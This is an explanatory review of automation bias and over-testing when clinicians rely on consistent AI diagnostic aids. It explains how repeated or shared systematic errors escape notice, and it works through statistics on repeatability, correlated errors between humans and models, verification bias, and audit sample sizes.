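# Automation bias and over-testing when clinicians use consistent AI diagnostic advice

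## Background: AI diagnostic advice, automation bias and over-testing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output in place of one's own checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In medicine, the aid might be software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, or a chatbot that lists the diseases a patient could have. These aids are usually right, and some find disease that a doctor, nurse or other clinician working alone would miss. They also tend to give the same answer to the same case every time, so if an aid handles some kind of case badly, every clinician who uses it for such a case gets the same wrong answer. A clinician who follows that answer may overlook a disease, treat one the patient does not have, or order unnecessary tests.

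### Forms of advice

Computers have given doctors diagnostic advice for decades. Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, contain a program that interprets the trace. Electronic patient record systems use rules to raise alerts about problems such as drug interactions. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) gives the example of a rule to order a chest X-ray if the patient has a temperature of 38.5 °C or more and coughs up green sputum. A doctor who disagrees can read the rule and see what triggered it.

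Newer aids learn from examples. Developers give a program thousands of images that experts have labelled, such as moles sorted into malignant and harmless, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. For a new image, it produces a score, a category or a mark on the image. Nobody can translate the internal numbers into ordinary medical reasons, as Holm and colleagues point out, so a doctor who doubts the output has little to check it against except the image.

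Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to a typed description of a case with a ranked list of diagnoses, reasons for each and suggested tests. The Miami Herald described a crowded market for such products, in which OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from medical journals, competes with a chatbot version of the reference work UpToDate, tools from Doximity and Abridge, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

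The timing of the advice also varies. An ECG machine can print its interpretation before the doctor has looked at the trace. Polyp-detection software analyses live video during a colonoscopy. A doctor can consult a chatbot at any stage, including after settling on a diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes two extremes of behaviour. At one, the clinician forms hypotheses first and then treats the output as one item of evidence. At the other, the output anchors the clinician's judgement from the start, and the clinician defers to it in any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as a framework and does not claim that anyone has shown its effect on patients. The order does matter for research, because an experimenter can tell who switched in response to the advice only if clinicians commit to an answer before they see it.

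### How widely clinicians use these aids

Language models have spread through American medicine in under three years. In October 2026 *JAMA* published a study of about 950,000 US clinicians who had used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 13.9% of their queries were about diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that questions outside the clinician's own specialty made up at least 35% of the total in every specialty and 88% in emergency medicine. Wrong answers to such questions are presumably the hardest to spot. Nonalgorithmic also notes that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence and that the study had no data on whether the answers were right. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician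 Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. By November more than half of physicians used AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, which sells such tools, reported in Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026).

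Image readers and similar products need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts about 1,600 AI devices authorised by September 2026, with more in radiology than in any other field. Evidence of their effects on patients is much scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every device cleared up to December 2025 and found three with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

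### Consistent advice and accurate advice

Advice is consistent when entering the same case again gives the same, or nearly the same, result. A trained image classifier meets this definition almost automatically, because its internal numbers stay fixed after training and the same pixels therefore produce the same score. A human reader's judgement drifts with fatigue and interruption. The classifier's consistency is guaranteed only for identical images. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, cite an eye-disease system that worked well on scans from one make of retinal scanner and poorly on scans from another, until its developers added a step to even out the differences.

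Language models need a longer explanation, because they contain a deliberate element of chance. A model writes its reply one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time. At each step it computes a score *s* for every possible next word, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random according to them. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much chance enters:

probability of word *i* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*sⱼ*/*T*) over all words *j*

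Suppose a model is choosing between two words, "pneumonia" with a score of 2 and "embolism" with a score of 1. It writes "pneumonia" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. At zero, by convention, it always picks the word with the higher score, although small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can still change the result when the scores are nearly equal. A low temperature therefore makes repeated answers more alike, but it does not make the scores more accurate.

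AI advice can be consistent but inaccurate. Researchers built a model to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, and Holm and colleagues recount that it systematically rated those with asthma as low-risk. The hospitals routinely sent these patients to intensive care, where continuous treatment improved their chances, and the model's predictions reflected their good survival without accounting for the treatment that explained it. A doctor who entered the same asthmatic patient five times would have received a low-risk score each time, although the patient's actual risk would not have changed.

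This error is systematic, meaning it recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case. A random error varies from one reading or query to the next. For example, a tired radiologist may make a slip they would catch after a night's sleep. Two readers, or a reader and an aid, have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases, which makes a second opinion from the other less useful than it seems. Machine-learning systems can also be poor at detecting cases unlike their training data. Challen and colleagues warn that such a system may keep making confident, wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs when a safer design would give no answer.

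### Automation bias, complacency and the errors that follow

Wrong advice can cause a clinician to make two kinds of error. A commission error is taking a wrong action because the aid advised it. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a commission error that did not involve AI. A patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, a seizure drug. The screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record, but assumed the screen was correct and gave the diltiazem. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

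The nurse in that case was paying attention and compared the two, so the episode was not an example of complacency, the reduced checking of an aid that has seemed reliable. Automation bias and complacency overlap in practice, and both are more likely when an aid has a good track record. Challen and colleagues report that people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. They add that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal.

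A wrong decision that follows wrong advice is not always a sign of bias. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who correctly believes that the hospital's chest-pain system outperforms the average cardiologist. The system puts the chance of condition A at 76%, the history and symptoms fit, and the doctor treats for A. But the patient has a rarer condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. This is a commission error, yet a doctor who habitually overruled a better diagnostician would harm more patients. Researchers therefore look for appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They measure the two separately, so a doctor who accepts all advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

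### From aviation to clinical decision support

Researchers first discussed automation bias in aviation, where autopilots and warning systems had taken over much of the crew's monitoring. Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or to think hard about what they have. *Black Box Warning* quotes their work in a discussion of language models for infectious disease. Medical research on automation bias came later and was scattered, often across studies designed to measure something else.

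Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), includes a systematic review of those scattered results, also published that year as a journal article with Roudsari and Wyatt. The review narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies, roughly a third from aviation and about two fifths from health care. Most of the health care studies concerned computer-aided detection on medical images or computer readings of ECGs. Most of the 74 studies found that decision support improved people's performance overall.

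To estimate the effect of wrong advice, Goddard pooled four health care studies that had a comparison group without the aid. Participants made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions (54%) with the faulty aid and on 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. The 42% error rate without the aid shows that these were hard cases, and many of the people who agreed with the bad advice would have gone wrong unaided. The pool is also small and rather mixed. Three of the studies tested ECG interpretation, while the fourth compared how well nurses caught errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions, and such orders are advice only in a loose sense.

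A second measure, which Goddard calls a negative consultation, is closer to the definition of automation bias. It counts cases in which the clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. In four studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The same studies also show why clinicians consult such systems. In Friedman's study, the correct diagnosis appeared only after consultation in 12% of cases and only before it in 6%. In Westbrook's, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of cases went from right to wrong. None of the four studies controlled for changes of mind that a second look alone might produce, and all predate today's language models.

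### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

Researchers need a reference standard to say that an aid is wrong. This is independent evidence that establishes what the patient had, such as a biopsy or a year or more of follow-up. Some diseases lack a good reference standard. Challen and colleagues note that experts vary in how they assign the label "pneumonia", so a learning system has no definitive diagnosis to learn from.

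Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the aid flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the aid clears. Values near 90% are realistic; Sánchez cites an automated test for diabetic eye disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The table shows how an aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would classify 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease.

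| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the patient | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Aid clears the patient | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 18 out of 116, or 15.5%. Most flags are false positives because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a tenth of them produces more false positives than true ones. If 20% of the patients had the disease, the same aid would flag 180 sick people and 80 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value would be 69%.

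A doctor has false confidence when their certainty in a diagnosis exceeds the chance that it is right. For example, a doctor may hear that the aid is "90% accurate" and wrongly conclude that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of disease. False confidence can also develop without this error. Goddard mentions a study by Walsham in which computer-aided detection made one less experienced reader more confident without apparently improving that reader's performance.

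### Over-testing and test cascades

Over-testing means ordering tests whose expected benefit to the patient does not justify their harm and cost. This depends on what the doctor could know when ordering the test, so a test that comes back normal may still have been a good idea. In the table, 116 patients are flagged, of whom 18 are sick and 98 are healthy. If only the sick can benefit from a biopsy and everyone bears the harm, a biopsy for every flagged patient is worthwhile when the benefit to a sick patient is more than about 6.4 times the harm and cost of one biopsy (116 divided by 18). A doctor who wrongly believed that 90% of flagged patients were sick would think 1.1 times was enough, and would order many tests that are not worthwhile. False confidence can also reduce testing, since a doctor who feels sure that a patient is well will stop looking for disease.

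One test result often sets off a chain of further tests and treatments, called a test cascade, and a diagnostic aid's wrong output can start one. In an ECG study by Southern that Goddard reviewed, 17 of 56 residents (doctors in specialist training) who saw an erroneous computer reading recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of patients whom the computer had wrongly labelled with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm and thin the blood. Treatment for a disease the patient does not have is fairly easy to recognise once the reference standard result is known. Over-testing is harder to establish because researchers have to decide in advance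 which tests a given case warrants, and competent doctors disagree about that.

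## Theory: why a repeated error is harder to notice than a random one

Clinicians rarely have a biopsy result or a year of follow-up when they decide whether to trust an aid. They can make quicker checks, such as entering the case again or asking a colleague, which reveal errors through disagreement. These checks often catch an error that varies between attempts, but an error that recurs every time produces no disagreement, so the clinician may be more confident after the check than before.

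### The measurement model

Suppose an aid estimates a number from a heart scan, such as the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pushes out with each beat. Each answer is the truth plus two errors:

answer = truth + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is the systematic error, which is fixed for a given kind of case, and *e* is the random error, which averages zero in the long run and has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of *σ*.

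A clinician who averages *n* answers cancels some of the random error and none of the systematic error. The mean squared error of that average, meaning its squared distance from the truth in a typical attempt, is

mean squared error = *b*² + *σ*²/*n*

For a single answer, *n* is 1 and the formula becomes bias squared plus noise squared. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman states it that way in Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. By noise he mainly means differences between people doing the same job, but the arithmetic is the same.

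Suppose a patient's true ejection fraction is 50%. One aid's readings scatter randomly around 50% with a standard deviation (*σ*) of 6 points, and another always reads 56%. For a single reading, both have a mean squared error of 36. Averaging nine readings reduces the first aid's mean squared error to 4, a typical error of 2 points, but leaves the second aid's at 36.

The clinician sees only the aid's answers, so can only compare them with each other. Subtracting one answer from another cancels the truth and *b*, leaving the difference between two random errors. The clinician can therefore estimate *σ* from the spread of repeated answers, but cannot learn *b* from it. If an aid answers 56 three times, the true value could be 56 with *b* = 0, or 50 with *b* = 6.

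Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, make the same point with targets at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, another's cluster off to one side, and others scatter. Someone who sees only the backs of the targets, where no bull's-eye is marked, can tell at a glance which teams' shots scatter but not which tight cluster is on the bull's-eye. For the same reason, researchers can measure how much doctors disagree about a patient without knowing the correct diagnosis.

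The three of them draw a different conclusion from this, however. They think noise is the error that people neglect, because people look for a cause when shots miss consistently (perhaps someone bent the rifle's gunsight) but not when they scatter. The two claims are compatible. A bias is easy to explain once someone has looked at the front of the target, while noise becomes visible only when several people judge the same case, which ordinary work seldom requires. Nesterak cites an example from their book, in which insurance executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was more like 55%.

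### Three answers from the same aid

Many diagnostic questions have a yes or no answer, so there is no amount *b* to measure. IUPAC, the international chemistry body, adapts the idea to categories in its definition of *systematic examination error*, which uses the fraction of results whose error recurs.

Suppose an erratic aid and a steady aid are each right 90% of the time. The erratic aid has a 10% chance of error on every query, regardless of the case. The steady aid is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the other 10%. A study that queried each aid once per case would give them the same score.

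If a clinician enters each case three times, the erratic aid gives three matching answers 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). About 0.14% of those matching sets are wrong (0.001 ÷ 0.73). In the other 27% of cases the answers conflict, which gives the clinician a reason to look harder. The steady aid gives three matching answers every time, and they are wrong in 10% of cases.

Agreement among an aid's repeated answers to the same case is excellent evidence if its errors are random, but worthless if it always gives the same answer. After a few dozen cases, a clinician could tell which kind of aid they have, because only the first kind gives conflicting answers, but the consistent aid looks better.

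Real aids fall between purely random and purely systematic error. Suppose an aid is always wrong on 5% of cases and makes enough random errors on the rest to bring its accuracy down to 90%. If it is asked about each case three times, all three answers will match in 86% of cases, and 5.8% of those matching answers will be wrong. Repetition exposes nearly all of the random errors but none of the systematic ones, which make up half the total.

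The temperature setting of a language model affects how much warning a clinician gets that an answer may be wrong. In the earlier example, a model gave "pneumonia" a score of 2 and "embolism" a score of 1. Suppose the patient has an embolism. At a temperature of 1, three queries would produce conflicting answers 59% of the time. At 0.2, they would conflict only 2% of the time, although the scores, and the mistake in them, would be the same.

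*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well a model's agreement with itself indicates that its answer is correct. Fifty-three students put science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the full-size GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of the runs. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less and was slightly more accurate. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but never strongly. These are hard questions for a 2025 model, and the 48% does not indicate how often a current model errs on patients. The same pattern can occur with medical images. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*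 (2026), Mistral Medium 3.1 gave almost perfectly repeatable answers on hand fractures but was about 38% accurate.

### A second reader

A second opinion helps to the extent that the second reader makes different mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that one reader is wrong and *q* the chance that the other is. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *pq*. The correlation *ρ* (rho) between their errors is 0 in that case and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. By definition, *ρ* is the excess of joint errors over *pq*, divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of an event with probability *p* is √(*p*(1−*p*)). Rearranging gives

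P(both wrong) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1−*p*)*q*(1−*q*))

The table applies this to a yes/no question and two readers who are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation *ρ* | Both wrong | Readers agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | One reader's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 87.4% | 4.2% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91.0% | 6.0% | 45% |
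| 0.8 | 8.2% | 96.4% | 8.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

As the correlation between the readers' errors rises, the readers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A department that judged new aids by how often they agreed with its doctors would prefer the aid that caught the fewest of the doctors' mistakes.

Even a small correlation between errors matters when errors are rare. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give a hypothetical example in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases, a language model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. That is about double the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent, yet *ρ* is only about 0.1. Accuracy figures alone do not determine how often two readers are both wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out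 that readers with error rates of 10% and 5% could both be wrong on 0.5% of cases, if their errors are independent, or on as many as 5%.

In two studies, *ρ* between people and models was roughly 0.3. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models from around 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list of five in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases overall. These percentages work out to a *ρ* of roughly 0.3 for both the best and the worst model. Outside medicine, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell if images were synthetic. It found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between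 humans and models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another.

On those numbers, a physician is a much better check on a language model than a second language model is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. On one set of benchmark questions, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using a second model from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models and read their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

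Physicians may also become a weaker check as models improve, because the cases a good model still gets wrong are more likely to be hard for everyone. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. The model missed four, and most of the intermediate and most of the senior physicians, working without it, missed the same four, though four cases are very few to generalise from. Results from mammography are more hopeful. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two image classifiers on cancers that two radiologists had both overlooked, and the classifiers detected 83% and 80% of them. The cases that were hard for radiologists and for the software still partly overlapped, since the classifiers did better on cancers that screening had caught (90% and 87%) and worse where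 experts disagreed about a lesion's location.

Readers who have never met can still make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to work separately on 27 versions of a missile-defence program, all from one specification. In 1984 they ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people go wrong there in the same way.

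All of this assumes that the clinician and the model answer independently, which they no longer do once either has seen the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the order of answering varied. The model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

One way to prove a shared error without knowing the truth is to present two opposite statements separately, as Gorbett and colleagues do with "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A reader that accepts both must be wrong about one. The method cannot detect a reader that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because its answers don't contradict each other. In the paper's illustration, two readers both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also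 both accept the true one. The method can prove those 6 shared errors, but the other 4 look like correct answers. If a reader were trained never to contradict itself, the method could prove almost none of its errors, whatever its error rate.

### Missing outcomes

The patient's eventual diagnosis would expose a systematic error, but often nobody establishes that diagnosis, and the aid's own output can be the reason. In *partial verification*, only some patients get the reference standard, usually those with a positive result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to men whose prostate-specific antigen level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancer in men below it.

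Among the 1,000 patients in the earlier table, the aid flagged 18 of the 20 sick patients and cleared the other 2, along with 882 healthy ones. If the clinic investigates everyone flagged and nobody cleared, it finds 18 cancers, all of which the aid flagged, so the aid's sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%. Even if the clinic also investigates a random tenth of the cleared patients, there is an 81% chance that this sample includes neither of the two missed patients. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, studies that drop unverified patients generally overstate sensitivity and understate specificity.

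Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each verified patient to represent similar unverified patients, but the correction is unreliable when there are few missed cases. In the example, each cleared patient in the sample counts as ten. The corrected sensitivity is still 100% if the sample contains neither missed patient, but 64% (18 out of 28) if it contains one. No sample of this size could produce the true figure of 90%.

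Verifying every patient's diagnosis may be unethical or impractical because the reference standard can be invasive. In a well-known study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram, the reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Many thyroid nodules never need an operation, and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that AI studies also miss patients when they use surgical results as their reference standard, because they leave out the majority of nodules that are not operated on.

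Treatment can also hide a diagnostic error. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician said in an interview that they often treat patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". If such a patient recovers, the clinician learns little about whether the diagnosis was right.

When someone does establish the diagnosis, it may be in another department months later. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* said they wanted to know what had happened to their patients but usually could not find out. Some kept handwritten lists to look up the records later. The news that reached them was mostly bad. In a German survey of ambulance staff and emergency physicians, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 95.4% of respondents said they would use an official way to learn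 the hospital's diagnosis if they had one.

A pattern would emerge slowly. Suppose an aid has a blind spot that affects 2% of patients, and a doctor uses it for ten patients a week. The doctor sees an affected patient about once every five weeks. If one outcome in five gets back to the doctor, they hear of a mistake about twice a year, and may well put each one down to a difficult case. Each colleague also hears of about two a year, in different patients. The aid is right for the other 98% of patients, which encourages complacency.

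### One aid in many hospitals

Hospitals that use the same diagnostic aid are exposed to the same errors. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) says that shared systems are increasingly common in health care, lending and hiring, partly because few institutions can afford to build their own. Sánchez discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts clinicians to possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers evaluated it. A clinician who sees one alert at a time cannot judge whether the model's risk scores are right on average.

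Computer scientists call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. One worry is that the same people lose out everywhere. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that individuals reliably got more uniform outcomes when decision-makers shared training data. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large pre-trained model, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even when it is more accurate than the alternative for each member alone.

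Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that critics have overstated the danger. In their main example, 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, and ten go without a job whether or not the firms share a hiring algorithm. They accept that this changes if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because a candidate whom one algorithm underrates could then be hired by a firm that uses a different one.

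Diagnosis is closer to the fixed-score case, since there is no quota of diagnoses to fill. When one hospital's aid wrongly clears a patient, a second hospital is more likely to find the disease if it uses a different aid. But different aids also give a healthy patient who seeks several opinions more chances of a false alarm. With a shared aid, a harmless finding that triggers a false alarm at one hospital will trigger it at the next, and may prompt another round of tests there.

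Hedden and Raghavan take seriously one objection, that a monoculture gives up the "wisdom of crowds", the accuracy that comes from pooling different judgements. A single product that combined several different algorithms could recover that accuracy, but they are unsure whether anyone can build such products in practice. They also think that sharing an algorithm may make its faults easier to find and remove, because all the results come from the same source. The sepsis model fits both sides of this argument. Hundreds of hospitals used it without an independent check, but when researchers finally ran one, their findings mattered to all of those hospitals.

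### The case for consistent aids

A systematic error, once found, is often easier to deal with than a random one. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, notes that users can correct for a known systematic error. In the heart-scan example, the aid that always reads 6 points too high becomes perfect when the clinician subtracts 6, but no subtraction would help with the scattered aid. For yes/no answers, the correction is a rule about when to ignore the aid. If the steady aid's bad tenth is all scans from one make of scanner, a hospital can stop using the aid on those scans and it will be right on all the others. Taking the majority of three answers from the erratic aid gives the right answer 97.2% of the time. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would need only a rule to disregard its score for them. Such rules depend on *b*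 staying the same, and a new scanner or a software update can change it.

Consistency also has value in itself. Kahneman and colleagues report that doctors given the same patient disagree on conditions including skin cancer, breast cancer, heart disease, tuberculosis and depression, and that there is considerable noise even in reading X-rays. Simple rules can remove much of this noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborn babies, eliminates noise among physicians "almost perfectly".

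An aid with a systematic error can therefore still be a better choice than a single doctor's estimate. Suppose doctors estimating an ejection fraction have no shared bias, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 8 points. One doctor's estimate then has a mean squared error of 64, compared with 36 for the aid that always reads 6 points too high. Averaging four doctors' estimates would reduce the mean squared error to 16, but a patient normally gets only one estimate.

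### What an audit costs

An audit, which compares an aid's answers with a reference standard on a sample of cases, would reveal the systematic errors that repetition and second opinions miss. The question is how many cases it needs. If a blind spot affects a share *s* of patients, a random sample of *n* patients contains none of them with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that probability has to be 5% or less:

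*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *s*)

If a blind spot affects 2% of patients, an auditor needs 149 verified cases for a 95% chance of including at least one example. That sample is manageable, but one wrong answer among 149 looks like an isolated mistake. For the same chance of seeing at least five examples, enough to notice what they have in common, the auditor would need 456 cases. Rarer faults need larger samples. The aid in the table of 1,000 patients misses two sick people per thousand, so an auditor would need to verify 1,497 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one missed case. The sample also has to include patients whom the aid cleared, because an audit of flagged patients alone would never find a missed case.

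Measuring shared errors takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a language model, a hospital should record its clinicians' diagnoses, run the model on the same cases without showing anyone its answers, and count how often both are wrong. The hospital would reject a model whose shared errors exceeded, for example, 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because so few shared errors occur that the estimate is too imprecise. With 20,000 cases, it would pass 60% of the time. They want hospitals to repeat the audit after any significant change to the model, and acknowledge that this will be hardest where vendors update often.

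Few hospitals could verify 20,000 diagnoses. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call a statistically rigorous evaluation on local data the ideal but accept that it may not be feasible. At a minimum, they ask each site to compare its scanners and patients with those in the vendor's tests. They also advise buyers to consider how likely people are to detect each expected kind of error.

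## Tests of AI models on their own: repeatability, certainty and recommended tests

Researchers find out how much of a real model's error is systematic by giving it the same questions many times and marking the answers, with no clinician involved.

### How often answers repeat

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked a range of small open-source models 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, ten times each. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option in at least nine of the ten runs. At a temperature of 0.3, MedLlama3, a model with extra training on medical text, was consistently right on 71% of the questions and consistently wrong on 24%. It was wrong and inconsistent on only 2%. Asking again would therefore have raised no doubt about roughly nine in ten of its wrong answers.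 BioMistral, a weaker medical model, was consistently right on 25% of the questions and consistently wrong on 49%.

A higher temperature makes a model's answers agree less often, and in theory it should also make agreement better evidence that an answer is right. This held for one medical version of Llama 3. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.7, its share of consistent answers fell from 88% to 60%, and the share of consistent answers that were right rose from 74% to 79%. For BioMistral, the share of consistent answers that were right fell from 34% to 20%.

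All of these models are much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and larger models seem to answer more consistently. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3. It was consistently wrong on 18% and inconsistently wrong on 1%, so nearly all of its errors were systematic.

The type of question also affects consistency. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two others on thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. Consistency between sessions was 93% to 95% on single-choice questions but 72% to 84% on multiple-choice ones.

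A model's recommendations can contradict each other more obviously when a decision has no agreed answer. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases that each required a choice between two options, such as whether to give a blood transfusion to a patient with borderline haemoglobin. They put each case to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenEvidence, in five separate sessions. In a summary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers write that models often changed their recommendation when the prompt was identical. OpenEvidence was the most consistent.

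The researchers advise clinicians to ask a model more than once or to try a second model. This is a good way to find out that a decision is a close call, but it would not have exposed most of MedLlama3's errors. OpenEvidence's consistency also does not show that its recommendations were better, because the researchers chose cases that have no single correct answer.

### Whether a repeated answer is more likely to be right

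Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), gave four models 94 multiple-choice quiz cases, 20 times each, at a temperature of 1, and tested whether agreement among the 20 answers distinguished right from wrong. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case the model got right had more agreement than a case it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.74 for GPT-5 and 0.67 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o it was 0.58, which could have been due to chance.

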